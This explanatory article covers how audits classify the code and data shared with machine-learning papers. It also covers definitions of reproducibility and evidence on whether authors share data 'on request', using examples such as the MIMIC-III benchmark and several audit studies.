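# How audits classify the code and data shared with machine-learning papers, and why reusing a public benchmark does not make a paper reproducible

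## What does an audit of shared code and data examine?

An audit of shared code and data is a systematic review of a set of papers against written criteria. The auditors record, for each paper, whether a reader can get the code and the data, how fully the text describes the experiment, or both. Machine-learning research rests mostly on computer experiments, in which researchers train a program on part of a dataset, test it on the rest and publish the score. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) classed 92% of 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences as empirical work of this kind. In principle, anyone could check such a result by running the same files again, but in practice many authors release only some of the files, or none. Over the past decade, several groups have audited the literature to find out how much of it a reader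 could check.

Researchers call the digital objects behind a result its artifacts. These include code, data, trained weights (the numbers a model has learned), configuration files, and logs. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computing, defines the term more narrowly. Its guide for reviewers, *Artifact Review and Badging*, limits artifacts to objects that the authors created for the study or that the experiment generated. A dataset borrowed from someone else doesn't easily fit this definition, which causes much of the trouble with audits.

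### From raw data to one reported number

A single published score can depend on a long series of files. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) introduced a benchmark (a public dataset with a fixed task and scoring rule, on which different groups can compare methods) for predicting what happens to patients in intensive care. In one of its four tasks, a model uses the measurements from a patient's whole stay to predict which of 25 conditions, such as pneumonia or diabetes, the patient has. The paper's best model scored 0.7764 on this task.

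The raw data come from MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified hospital records. According to PhysioNet's *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (2016), it covers over forty thousand patients who stayed in the critical care units of one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Harutyunyan and colleagues first select records with a script that drops every hospital admission with more than one intensive-care stay or a transfer between units, and every patient under 18. This cuts more than 60,000 stays to 42,276. In preprocessing, one script removes 45 million clinical events that the researchers could not reliably match to a stay. Another keeps 17 physiological variables, corrects the units and removes extreme outliers. About 31 million of more than 250 million events remain.

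The next script splits the records into training and test sets. It sets aside 15% of the patients (5,070 people) for testing. Because it splits by patient rather than by stay, no patient's records appear in both sets.

Before training their neural networks, the authors resampled each patient's measurements to regular intervals and filled each gap with the previous value or, if there was none, a "normal" value for that variable. A footnote refers readers to the code repository for those values. The authors trained several kinds of model, searched over hyperparameters (settings such as network size, which training does not learn) and kept the best-performing models.

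The last step was to compute an AUC-ROC for each condition. This is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, and guessing gives 0.5. The values ranged from 0.6834 for ordinary high blood pressure to 0.9089 for acute cerebrovascular disease, and the unweighted average over the 25 conditions is the 0.7764. Giving common conditions more weight would produce a different average from the same predictions.

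Even in this careful account, two counts don't match. Harutyunyan and colleagues selected 42,276 stays and write that they applied no additional filtering for this task, but its training and test sets together hold 41,902, which is 374 fewer. The difference is probably harmless, but the passage that gives the counts does not explain it, so a reader who wants to know which stays were dropped has to check the code.

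Every step in the chain has an artifact that can record it:

| Step | Artifact that records it | What a reader cannot settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Dataset files with a version number | Which release the authors used |
| Selection | Selection script, or a list of record identifiers | Which records they dropped |
| Preprocessing | Preprocessing code, or the processed dataset | How they treated units, outliers and gaps |
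| Split | File that assigns each record to training, validation or test | Whether a new score comes from the same test records |
| Training | Training code, configuration, software versions, random seeds | What they ran, as opposed to what they summarised |
| Model selection | Search settings, logs, weights of the chosen model | How many variants they tried, and on which data they chose |
| Scoring | The model's predictions and the evaluation code | How predictions became the reported number |

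The table is coarse. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2022) list 41 design decisions in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* that can lead an experiment to a false conclusion, from the choice of rival methods to the order of the training examples. They note that researchers make some of these decisions passively. They also cite an earlier survey in which only 4% of AI studies shared their outcomes (the model's raw predictions).

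That last figure is unfortunate, since predictions take little effort to check. In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) want authors to submit logs, predictions and evaluation code with their papers. In their trial with five experienced reviewers, a short evaluation script took about five minutes to check and a long one took 45 minutes to an hour. They concede that an author could forge the predictions.

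### Availability audits, documentation audits and reproduction studies

In an availability audit, someone checks each paper for a link or a statement about code and data. In more careful audits, they also follow the link. Hicsonmez and colleagues surveyed code release this way for papers at five machine-learning and computer-vision conferences from 2021 to 2025. Coakley and colleagues had a language model read the text of 56,800 papers. The model could not open links, so they counted a paper as having open code if its text mentioned a link.

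An audit like this shows that a reader could find shared code or data, but not that the repository is complete or matches the paper. Deciding what counts as access, and as the paper's own code, is also harder than it sounds. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a common case in which authors release the trained model and the code to run it but withhold the training code, so nobody can tell which data and training procedure produced the model. Coakley and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no coding scores a partial repository the same as a complete one.

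A documentation audit examines what a paper's text reports. For *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) sampled 101 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. They scored each paper on 27 yes-or-no indicators covering the raw data, the extraction method, the processed dataset, the analysis and the results. Some papers had near-perfect scores and others lacked almost everything, and the team judged that almost half would be challenging to reproduce. They also recorded 427 design and reporting problems, and only one paper had none. Coakley and colleagues combined a documentation audit with their check for code and data, using their model to identify pseudocode, data splits, hardware, software versions and experimental setup.

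Auditors who read only a paper's text can find missing details and visible mistakes, such as never testing a model on unseen data, but they cannot show that the text is true. Hicsonmez and colleagues mention experiments in which the code lets a model learn from the test data, with no sign of this in the paper.

Testing whether a paper's results can be reproduced requires repeating the experiment, as reproduction studies do. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) selected the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They excluded eight because they could not get the data or the hardware. They spent at most 40 hours on each of the other 22, running the original code if it existed and writing their own if it did not.

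When such an attempt succeeds, it shows that outsiders could reach the paper's conclusion with the material they had. A failure is harder to interpret. For 12 of the 22 papers, the team used up the 40 hours before finishing every experiment, and it acknowledges that its own implementations may contain bugs. These attempts also take so much labour that samples stay small, while the five conferences in Coakley and colleagues' audit now publish more than 12,000 papers a year.

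The three kinds of study are easy to confuse because each tends to produce a percentage. Coakley and colleagues estimate that the reproducibility rate of empirical AI papers reached 64% in 2024. They weighted the success rates from the 22-paper study by the shares of papers with open data alone and with open code and data. They state that they inferred the figure without direct testing and call it highly uncertain, but a reader who sees only the 64% could easily think that someone had rerun the papers.

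### What "reproducible" means

Coakley and colleagues use the definition of reproducibility from Gundersen (2020), *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*. Reproducibility is the ability of independent investigators to reach the same conclusions by following the documentation that the original authors shared, which can be text, code or data. Rerunning the original code on the original data shows that the files produce the published number, which they could do even if the code contained a mistake. Reproducing the result means that someone else carries out the experiment and reaches the paper's conclusion, even if the exact numbers differ.

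Gundersen distinguishes three degrees of reproducibility by how closely the new results must match the original ones. Gundersen and colleagues illustrate them with a 1998 comparison of two neural networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, in which a convolutional network beat a plainer design. If a new team's networks give every test image the same label as the original networks did, the experiment is outcome reproducible. If the labels differ but the same analysis, comparing error rates, still puts the convolutional network ahead, it is analysis reproducible. If the team uses a different metric and still reaches the original conclusion, it is interpretation reproducible. The labels from the 1998 experiment were never published, so nobody can test for outcome reproducibility, the strictest degree.

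Other organizations define these terms differently, so readers have to check which definitions a paper uses. ACM calls a result "reproduced" when an independent group obtains it with the original authors' artifacts, and "replicated" when the group develops its own artifacts independently. ACM used the opposite definitions until *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped them, and papers that earned a badge before the change keep it with the old meaning. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for consistent results across studies that each collect their own data.

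A team that writes new code and runs it on the same public dataset has reproduced the result by Gundersen's definition, replicated it by ACM's, and done neither by the National Academies'. Work can also fall between the categories of a single scheme. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) reran papers' own code and data on different machines and, using ACM's terms, placed this work somewhere between reproduction and replication.

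### Four types, and the question they raise

Gundersen also sorts reproduction attempts by the material they start from:

- **R1, description:** only the text of the paper.
- **R2, code:** the text and the code.
- **R3, data:** the text and the data.
- **R4, experiment:** the text, the code and the data.

Auditors also apply these labels, first used for reproduction attempts, to papers. A reader can obtain the data but not the code for a data-only paper (R3), and both for a code-and-data paper (R4). The numbers do not rank papers by scientific merit. Sharing more material makes a result easier to reproduce, and in the 22-paper study the code-and-data papers fared much better. But reproducing a result with the original files confirms the finding only for that code on that data, while reproducing it with new code is evidence that the finding does not depend on one implementation.

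Gundersen defines R3 by what the original investigators shared. The 1998 MNIST comparison fits because its authors released the dataset themselves, but thousands of later papers have used datasets that other people released, which makes R3 awkward to apply. When Gundersen and colleagues classified papers for the 22-paper study, they counted the data as available if they could find the dataset online, whoever hosted it. Coakley and colleagues count a paper as using open data if it relies on a well-known public dataset. Under rules like these, authors who publish their processed records, split files and predictions can get the same mark for data as authors who publish nothing and only name a benchmark.

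A paper that uses a public dataset may still be missing everything below the first row of the table above. Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* that sharing a dataset alone is insufficient and that authors also need to share the specific splits and document the preprocessing. Someone who had MIMIC-III but none of the scripts would have to work out from the paper's text which 42,276 of the 60,000 stays to use.

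MNIST's creators derived it from a larger public collection of handwriting, but the exact processing steps have since been lost. When Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, followed the published recipe for the training set, they got one zero too many and one eight too few. They traced the extra zero to a duplicate that the creators had removed. In this case the loss did little harm: a standard network trained on the rebuilt digits had an error rate of 0.81% on the original test set, compared with 0.82% for one trained on the original digits. Users of MIMIC-III have more reason to worry, because a second group has built its own prediction tasks from the same database, with preprocessing and variable choices that Harutyunyan and colleagues describe as quite different.

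## When does an artifact count as accessible and as the paper's own?

An auditor who finds a link in a paper has to check two things before recording that the authors shared their code or data. The files must be accessible, meaning that any reader can get them now, from a place the authors name, without having to ask for them. They must also be the paper's own, meaning that the authors made or adapted them for this study.

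Whether an artifact is accessible and whether it is the paper's own are separate questions. Anyone can download MNIST, but almost none of the researchers who use it helped make it. A script that researchers wrote for their paper but share only by email is the paper's own, but readers can't download it directly. Harutyunyan and colleagues wrote scripts for their paper that turn MIMIC-III into a benchmark and put them in a public repository, so the scripts are both accessible and the paper's own.

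"Ownership" here refers to an artifact's origin, not its copyright, and "paper-owned" is not an established term. Gundersen and colleagues try to establish whether a repository holds the original implementation or somebody else's, while Coakley and colleagues look for code for the work the paper describes. ACM comes closest to a formal definition, with a badge for author-created artifacts in a public archive. In practice, auditors check access first, since they often cannot tell whose files they are without opening them.

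### What the authors write about their code

Coakley and colleagues gave their language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a list of cases to mark yes and a list to mark no. The model had to return its answer with a supporting quotation from the paper. For open code, the answer is yes if the authors do any of the following:

- state plainly that they are releasing the code for this paper's work;
- link directly to a repository, on GitHub for example, that contains the code for the paper's method;
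- state that the code is in the supplementary material, in an appendix or behind an anonymous review link (an address that hides the authors' names from reviewers).

The answer is no if the authors only do one of these:

- promise the code for later, as in "code will be made available";
- offer it on request;
- discuss a third party's tool or platform that they used, without providing their own implementation;
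- link to a dataset, benchmark or corpus that does not clearly host source code as well;
- link to a general website, a personal homepage, a demonstration page or a project overview page.

If the text is ambiguous, the model must also answer no.

Most of these lines concern access. The ones about third-party tools and datasets concern ownership, and they keep a paper from getting credit for someone else's code. The line about project pages is strict, because the repository is often one click away from such a page.

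Some papers are hard to classify with these lists. In one NeurIPS 2024 paper that Coakley and colleagues quote, the authors write that their replication code is in the supplementary material and that they will put it on GitHub once the paper is accepted, which fits one item on each list. In an AAAI 2021 paper on evolutionary algorithms, the authors state that the source code and instructions are in the supplement. The model answered yes, as the written rule requires, but the human labeller had answered no. For a NeurIPS 2022 paper, the model answered yes because the authors had ticked "Yes" beside a question about including code on the conference checklist. The human labeller again disagreed, and seems right in this case, since a tick doesn't show where the code is.

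The prompt also had a separate question about experiment code, the scripts that produce a paper's results, as distinct from method code, which implements its method. Among the 325 empirical papers used to develop the prompt, 29 shared method code and 18 shared experiment code. The team considered 18 too few to test the model on and left the question out of the large audit. The audit's "open code" figures therefore cover only method code, and a paper can count as open without sharing the scripts that produced its results.

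The 325 papers came from an older audit in which people had also confirmed that the code was still at the link. Coakley and colleagues dropped that check when they relabelled the papers for their model, so a 2015 paper whose repository disappeared years ago still counts as open. This is defensible for studying how authors' habits have changed, because the mention shows what they did at the time. To find out whether the code is available today, someone has to open the link.

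### What is at the link

*Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa, 2024) examined 56 papers on using neural networks to find faults in programs, published at software engineering conferences from 2019 to 2022. Of these, 41 linked to a repository. When the reviewers opened the links, five led to a repository that was empty or appeared not to exist, though it may have been private. Excluding those five left 36 papers with accessible code, which lowered the share from 73% to 64%.

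Mukhtar and colleagues suspect that reviewers never looked at the five repositories, or that the authors had promised to fill them if the paper was accepted. Five failures out of 41 are too few to estimate a general rate, and the papers come from one area of software engineering. Still, the failures give a rough idea of how much a count of mentioned links can overstate how many artifacts are accessible.

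A working link can also stop working soon afterwards. For *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) collected 104 papers on using language models to confirm security vulnerabilities in software, and looked for each paper's artifact in three steps:

1. Attribution: identify the paper's main artifact from its full text and the publisher's pages.
2. Live check: query GitHub, the data archives Zenodo and Figshare, or the web address itself to see whether the artifact responds.
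3. Search for the missing: if no artifact has turned up, go through the paper and its preprint record, search the web for the exact title, search GitHub, and then stop.

On 8 August 2026, Chen counted 59 of the 104 papers (57%) as having a publicly accessible artifact. Two others passed the first check, but their files were on 4open.science, which hosts repositories for anonymous peer review, and were marked as expired when Chen returned to download them. Chen reclassified both as unreachable. Links of this kind are meant to lapse after the review, so they fit poorly on Coakley and colleagues' yes list. An auditor who counts them should at least record the date of the check. Chen also recorded the version identifier of each downloaded repository, so that later changes would not alter what the study had examined.

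The strictest access rule comes from *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning papers. To sort papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference by what their authors had released, *RECLAIM* used a language model with tools for searching and opening GitHub, web pages and Hugging Face (a site that hosts models and datasets). An artifact counts as available if one of these tools can reach it, and as unavailable if it is behind a paywall, a sign-up form or a permission request.

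Under its instructions, the model must not credit an artifact just because the authors write that it is available. For each verdict, it must record whether it opened the artifact, searched and found nothing, had a tool fail or relied on the paper's text. A repository earns no credit for code if it is dead, private, empty or a placeholder for future code, or if it holds only demonstrations or website files. Of the 1,000 papers the model processed, Salunkhe and colleagues counted 687 as fully verified. A language model with the right tools can therefore follow links, but it will not always reach a verdict.

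The rule about sign-up forms suits Salunkhe and colleagues' project better than a general audit. They were choosing papers for software agents to reproduce unaided, and an agent couldn't get past a form to reach the dataset. A person could create a free account in a few minutes. Whether a paper should lose credit for that delay depends on who the audit is for, and auditors ought to say who that is.

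An auditor can confirm that code exists by finding one working repository, but a search that finds nothing may only have used the wrong words. Salunkhe and colleagues opened the evidence behind every availability verdict for 200 papers, and where the model had found no code, they had a second, more capable model search the web again. Chen's method takes less work. It uses a fixed search with a stopping point and labels a paper "not located" if nothing turns up, since the search can't show that no code exists.

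### Whose code is it?

The papers in the 22-paper reproduction study were famous, and other programmers tend to write their own versions of popular methods, so a web search will turn those up along with the authors' code. Gundersen and colleagues first checked each paper for a link. If there was none, they searched Google for the study's name, then for the name followed by "github", and finally looked at the main authors' web pages. They did not write to anyone, because they held that the documentation should contain everything a reader needs.

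The auditors accepted an implementation as the original if it was explicitly described as part of the original study or if one of the paper's authors maintained it. They treated anything else as a third party's work. A successful run of a third party's version shows that the published description was good enough for that person to build something that works, but it is no evidence about the program that produced the published numbers.

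These conditions are sensible but rough. A repository still passes if its author keeps developing it for years after the paper. One of the seven papers that the team classed as having both code and data introduced XGBoost, a method for making predictions with decision trees that is also available as a widely used software library. The current library is the authors' project, but it is not the version used in the experiments. In three of the 22 studies, the team could not tell which version of the code the authors had used. The conditions can also exclude the original code, for instance if a student uploads it under a nickname and never mentions the paper.

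Ownership is even harder to judge when authors build inside someone else's software. Coakley and colleagues give the example of a NeurIPS 2015 paper whose authors implemented their algorithms within Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source machine-learning system, and cited its repository. Both the human and the model marked the code as open, although the model's supporting note included the caveat that the authors do not state that their own implementations are available. Anyone can download Vowpal Wabbit, and the authors may well have contributed their algorithms to it, but the paper's text doesn't make clear whether they did. Under the rule about third-party tools, the code should probably not have been marked as open.

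Chen found that one anonymous repository, which the audit had attributed to a paper on a system called PAGENT, was a copy of the repository of a different project, a benchmark named FaultLine. This looks more like an ownership problem, though Chen groups it with the expired links as another way in which availability changes over time. The files could be downloaded, so an automatic check of the link would have passed them. Only someone who looked inside, and who knew or could find the other project, would notice that they belonged to it.

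Even careful rules can count a third party's code as the paper's own. Salunkhe and colleagues describe their categories as reflecting what each paper's authors chose to release. Yet their instructions tell the model to credit any public, non-empty repository with enough code to run the experiment, and the criteria for code don't exclude a third party's version. This may not matter much for testing agents, since the agent needs code that works. But in an audit of authors' sharing habits, it would credit them with someone else's work.

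### Compiled, partial and evaluation-only code

Some releases pass both tests and still leave out what a reader needs. The table shows that the audits' classifications differ most in these cases. Each cell shows whether the paper counts as sharing its code under that team's rules.

| Case | Coakley and colleagues | Gundersen and colleagues | Salunkhe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link leads to a dead or empty repository | Yes | No | No |
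| The authors' code is online but the paper does not mention it | No | Yes, if a search finds it | Yes, if a search finds it |
| The authors released only a compiled program | No stated rule | No | No stated rule |
| The code covers some of the experiments | Yes | Yes, if it covers at least one | Only if it covers the chosen experiment |
| There is code for evaluation but none for training | Yes | No stated rule | Only if evaluation alone can test the claim |

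A compiled program is code already translated into machine instructions, so a reader can run it but cannot read it to see how it works. Gundersen and colleagues found compiled programs in two studies and classed both as data-only papers (R3). They failed to reproduce either study and concluded that sharing code nobody can inspect is "like not sharing code at all." This fits their definition of reproducibility, because an investigator who cannot read the program cannot check that it does what the paper describes or learn from it any details the paper omits.

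Two studies are weak evidence for such a firm conclusion, and the decision to class the two papers as data-only also affected the study's main result. Under that classification, the team reproduced at least part of six out of seven code-and-data papers (86%) and five out of 15 data-only papers (33%). If it had classed them as code-and-data papers and still failed to reproduce any part of them, the figures would have been six out of nine (67%) and five out of 13 (38%). Sharing code would still look helpful, but the gap would be much smaller.

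The difference between the first two columns of the table also affects the 64% reproducibility rate that Coakley and colleagues estimated. Their estimate takes an 86% figure from papers whose code people had found and could read, and applies it to papers that only mentioned code. Dead links and empty repositories would bias the estimate upward. Code that exists but isn't mentioned in the paper biases it downward, though probably by less now that many authors link their repositories.

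Partial code is common. Among the 36 repositories that Mukhtar and colleagues could open, all but one contained code for the model that the paper proposed. The exception had code for an intermediate task but none for the learning model. Three quarters lacked code for the baselines, the rival methods that the papers claimed to beat. Without it, a reader could probably run the new model but could not check the comparison. Only about 14% had the code for choosing hyperparameters, although many of the papers describe such a search. Often the team found fixed values in the code instead, and suspected that these could be the last ones the authors tried before uploading.

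Gundersen and colleagues counted a paper as sharing code if the code for its method was public for even one experiment, and they attempted only the experiments that the code covered. Five of the 22 studies shared code for the method but not the experiment scripts, and one shared code for only part of the method. The team was stricter about data preparation. A paper counted as data-only if the processed data had not been shared and rebuilding it meant rewriting several complex stages or editing records by hand.

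Salunkhe and colleagues avoid the vagueness of "partial" by first choosing one experiment from each paper. They pick the one that needs the fewest resources while still testing the central claim, and a repository that supports only some other configuration does not count. Because the verdict covers only that experiment, a paper can pass even if no code is shared for most of its tables.

Choosing the experiment in advance also helps with the releases that Hicsonmez and colleagues complain about, which lack only the training code. Such a release is accessible and the authors' own, but whether it is enough depends on the claim. If the authors claim that their model reaches a certain score, a reader can test that by running the model on the test data. If they claim that a new way of training produces better models, the reader needs the training code. Salunkhe and colleagues accept evaluation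 code only where evaluation is enough to test the claim.

Their rules also apply an ownership test to the weights. Weights do not count if the only ones available are those of the base model, the general-purpose model that the paper builds on. One entry they print seems to break this rule. The SharpZO paper adapts OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP to new tasks, and its entry lists the weights as available because anyone can download CLIP. This matters little here, since the adaptation takes about 13 minutes on one graphics processor, but it shows how easily a well-known public file can be counted as a paper's own, even under a rule that forbids it.

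### Data behind a gate

The access test is hardest to apply to medical data. PhysioNet gives MIMIC-III only to credentialed researchers, who must complete a course on research with human subjects and sign a data use agreement. Under Salunkhe and colleagues' rule, the data are therefore unavailable. A paper that uses MIMIC-III would probably pass under Coakley and colleagues' rule, which accepts well-known public datasets and any dataset with a proper citation.

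One of their printed examples is a NeurIPS 2019 paper that trained programs to play the board game Diplomacy on records of human games. Researchers who want the records must write to an email address, summarise their purpose and sign a confidentiality agreement, and the model marked this dataset as not open. PhysioNet's requirements for MIMIC-III are much the same, but the rules treat the two datasets differently, mainly because MIMIC-III is famous.

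There are better reasons to treat credentialed datasets differently from data available on request. PhysioNet publishes its conditions for access to MIMIC-III and applies them to every applicant, and researchers who use the dataset in a paper have no say in who gets in. Access by request depends on whether somebody answers. Even so, a credentialed dataset is not directly accessible if that means any reader can get it now, and an auditor who can only write yes or no will mislead people either way. Recording "controlled access" as a separate answer, with the conditions, would take little extra work.

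Pointing readers to similar data does not make a paper's own data accessible. In another example from Coakley and colleagues, a method for generating artificial blood-sugar records was trained on a private dataset, and the paper mentioned two public sources with comparable patients. Coakley and colleagues again classified the data as not open, which seems right, since a reader could try the method on the public records but could not repeat the experiment.

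Authors can usually share the scripts they wrote to process a dataset, even when they can't share the data. Gundersen and colleagues point out that researchers who use other people's datasets may not be free to publish the versions they have processed. Scripts need not contain any patient's records. Harutyunyan and colleagues could not give MIMIC-III to their readers, but anyone with PhysioNet access to the data can run their scripts and rebuild the benchmark.

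## What is "available upon request" worth?

Authors who do not post their data or code often write a sentence about it instead. The common wordings differ in what they commit the authors to:

- "The data are publicly available," with no source. The authors assert that the files are already public and owe the reader nothing more. A reader who cannot work out which files they mean has no way to test the claim.
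- "We will release the code." The authors promise to publish the files for everyone. Readers can check later whether they did, but without a date nobody can say when the authors have broken the promise.
- "Available on request." The authors promise to send the files to anyone who asks. A reader can only find out whether they will by writing to them.
- "Available on reasonable request." The authors promise the same but keep the right to decide which requests are reasonable.
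- No statement at all. The authors promise nothing, though some will share if somebody asks.

*Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) states that legal restrictions prevent the release of its database of papers and the script that downloaded them. It offers to answer all inquiries instead, so a reader who writes can expect an explanation but no files.

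Auditors usually score code and data as not shared if the authors only promise to release them later or offer them on request, because a reader can't get the files now. Someone who has only the paper also can't tell whether an author will reply quickly or has retired or lost the data. If a promise scored the same as a repository, authors would have less reason to build the repository.

Not every reviewer follows this practice. *Applications of machine learning to undifferentiated chest pain in the emergency department* (Stewart, Lu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 23 studies and reported that two had shared their datasets. One offered its data on reasonable request and the other's link no longer worked, so neither passes the access test. The review's table also has a "Yes" for the code of a proprietary model that researchers can request. Footnotes disclose all this, but counting only the "Yes"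 entries gives the wrong total.

Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2025) handled this better in *Research Artifacts in Secondary Studies*. Their audit of 537 literature reviews in software engineering puts "By Request" (16 papers) and "Dead Link" (22) in separate columns, so readers can regroup the papers. They were alarmed that any review used the request wording, because a literature review draws on published papers and should have nothing confidential to protect.

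Auditors should also check a bare claim that data are public. *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing* (Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, 2023) combined audits of medical papers from 2016 to 2021 and estimated that 8% of the papers declared their data public but only 2% had made them public.

### What happened when researchers asked

Several teams have tested "available upon request" statements by sending requests. None of the studies below sampled machine-learning papers, and most cover medicine or the natural and social sciences.

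*A framework for linking literature-based knowledge integration and infrastructure-supported knowledge integration* (Awoke, Ghaemi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a systematic review of 37 survey-based studies on climate change, violent conflict and household food security. Twenty had no availability statement and ten offered data on request. Two had public data and code, two had a public dataset without code, two described their data as restricted or unavailable, and one marked the statement as not applicable.

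The team then wrote to the corresponding author of each of the 35 papers whose data and code were not both public. Thirty never replied, and one email bounced. Two replied but gave no access, one because they no longer had the data and the other because the team did not meet their conditions. Another sent data and code that would not run, and further emails did not solve the problem. Only one sent material that worked. Including the two public packages, the team had usable data and code for three of the 37 papers (8%).

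Awoke and colleagues do not break these outcomes down by statement, so their figures don't show whether the ten authors who had offered their data replied more often than the others. Only one request succeeded, so at most one of the ten offers was good. The sample is small, though, and the team asked for working code as well as data, which is fairly demanding.

Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, ran a much larger test in biomedicine. They examined every article that the open-access publisher BioMed Central published in January 2019 across its 333 journals, which require an availability statement. The most common wording, used in 42% of 3,416 statements, was that the data were available on reasonable request. The team requested data for all 1,792 papers that offered it on some form of request. They received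 replies for only 254 papers (14%) and data for 122 (6.8%).

Gabelica (2021), *Data sharing practices among authors of biomedical publications*, is the doctoral thesis behind the paper. It reports 123 datasets rather than the paper's 122 and describes the email exchanges. Of 22 authors who first wanted a signed confidentiality or data transfer agreement, eight sent their data and ten stopped replying once they had the signed document. Two wanted payment, and one asked what advantage there would be in sharing. Five of the datasets that arrived were PDF or Word files, which are hard to reanalyse.

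The requests were not ideal. Gabelica sent them from a personal account, with one reminder, and did not look for new addresses when 77 emails bounced or try the other co-authors. The team also had no plans to analyse the data, and one author declined for that reason. One could fairly argue that a request from someone who won't use the data is unreasonable. But most authors did not raise that objection, since 1,461 never answered.

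Gabelica and colleagues conclude that authors who offer their data share it no more often than authors who offer nothing. Their sample can't establish this, because they wrote only to authors who had made an offer. An earlier study in the thesis allows the comparison. Of 619 clinical trials in anaesthesiology, one of the 24 with a data-sharing statement yielded data, as did 23 of the 595 without one. That is about 4% in each group, though the figure for trials with a statement is based on a single dataset.

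Tedersoo, Küngas and colleagues (2021), in *Data sharing practices and data availability upon request differ across scientific disciplines*, looked for the data behind one critical result in each of 875 papers, published in *Nature* and *Science* between 2000 and 2019 and covering nine disciplines. Where the data were missing or incomplete, they wrote to the authors, 310 in all. They obtained data in 39.4% of cases, were refused in 19.4% and got no reply in 41.3%, even after two reminders. Requests succeeded in 42.3% of cases where the paper had declared its data available on request and 38.3% where it had not, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

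When a paper in this sample named another source, such as an archive or the journal's supplementary files, the team found the data in all but five cases. This is probably the best evidence for scoring a repository differently from a promise to share data on request, since papers of both kinds came from the same two journals.

Requests also succeeded less often for older papers. Tedersoo and colleagues obtained data from 56% of the authors they contacted about papers from 2010 to 2019, but from only 29% for the decade before. They also write that authors ignored 49% of requests about the newer papers and 29% about the older ones, but these two figures must be swapped, since 56% and 49% add up to more than 100%. *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours*, an experiment on how scientists respond to data requests, repeats the error by giving 49% as the rate for recent papers.

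Tedersoo and colleagues obtained data about six times as often as Gabelica and colleagues. They wrote from institutional addresses, named the exact figure or table they needed and sent a second reminder. The vaguer emails in Gabelica's study may have reduced the number of replies, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference. *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours* used Gmail accounts and deliberately generic wording, and 54% of the scientists it contacted still replied, although a reply does not mean they shared data. Those scientists had published in *Nature*-branded journals and *PNAS*, so the journal may matter more than the email.

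*An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility* (2018) tested a journal's policy rather than individual statements. From February 2011, *Science* required authors to provide data and code to readers who asked after publication. Stodden, Seiler and Ma drew a random sample of 204 papers published after that date, obtained artifacts for 44% of them and reproduced the findings of 26%. They call the policy better than none but insufficient for reproducibility. The 44% is a share of all sampled papers, not of requests sent, so it doesn't compare directly with the other studies. It also comes from one prestigious journal whose authors had a stated duty to respond.

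Reminding authors that a journal requires them to share data may not help much. Savage and Vickers (2009), in *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, asked ten authors for data and reminded the four who refused of the journal's requirement. None changed their answer.

Hamilton and colleagues reviewed many of these experiments. In medicine, researchers who asked for data got them between 0% and 37% of the time, depending on the study, and those who asked for code got it between 0% and 23% of the time. The range for data was 0–100% where authors had offered to share and 0–30% where the paper had no statement. This is some evidence that authors who offer to share are more likely to do so, but the ranges are very wide, a few of the studies involved a dozen requests or fewer, and the methods differed too much for the reviewers to combine the figures.

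Two tests of explicit offers had less hopeful results. *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* contacted authors whose statements offered their data and, by Hamilton and colleagues' count, obtained it in four of 32 cases. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* followed the exact procedure in each of five "upon request" statements and could not reach anyone.

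Medical researchers share code on request no more often than they share data. This gives little support to the idea that machine-learning authors would share more often because much of what they would have to send is code, which contains no patient data.

### Does promised code appear later?

There is much less evidence about promises to release code. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), a study of the checklists submitted with language-processing papers, notes that some authors may tick the code item when they only intend to release the code later. It also cites figures from the 2019 ICML conference, where 43% of accepted papers had code at submission and 64% linked to code in their final version, so roughly a fifth added code after submission.

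These figures do not give the share of promises that authors kept, because they stop at publication and some of those who added code may never have promised any. Papers that still promise code in their published version are harder to assess. The closest evidence on those is the handful of empty or missing repositories that Mukhtar and colleagues found, some of which the authors may have promised to fill. To measure the share of promises kept, someone would have to collect published papers that promise code and search for it a year or two later.

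ICSME 2026, a software-engineering conference, told authors to provide their data at submission, explain why they could not, or promise to publish it on acceptance. The organisers warned that such a promise, even if innocent, can make reviewers wonder why they cannot see the data.

### When authors cannot publish their data

Some authors have no right to release what they used. In Gabelica's biomedical sample, 14 authors said that their patients had not consented to sharing with other researchers or that an ethics committee prohibited it, and six said that the data belonged to someone else. Among the anaesthesiology trials, four authors cited national law in Norway or Denmark. Licences and commercial interests can also prevent release, as with the proprietary chest-pain model. *A review of data sharing statements in observational studies* (McDonald, Schultze and colleagues, 2017) found that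 63% of the observational studies in the *BMJ* from 2015 to 2017 had a statement implying that the authors could not share the data.

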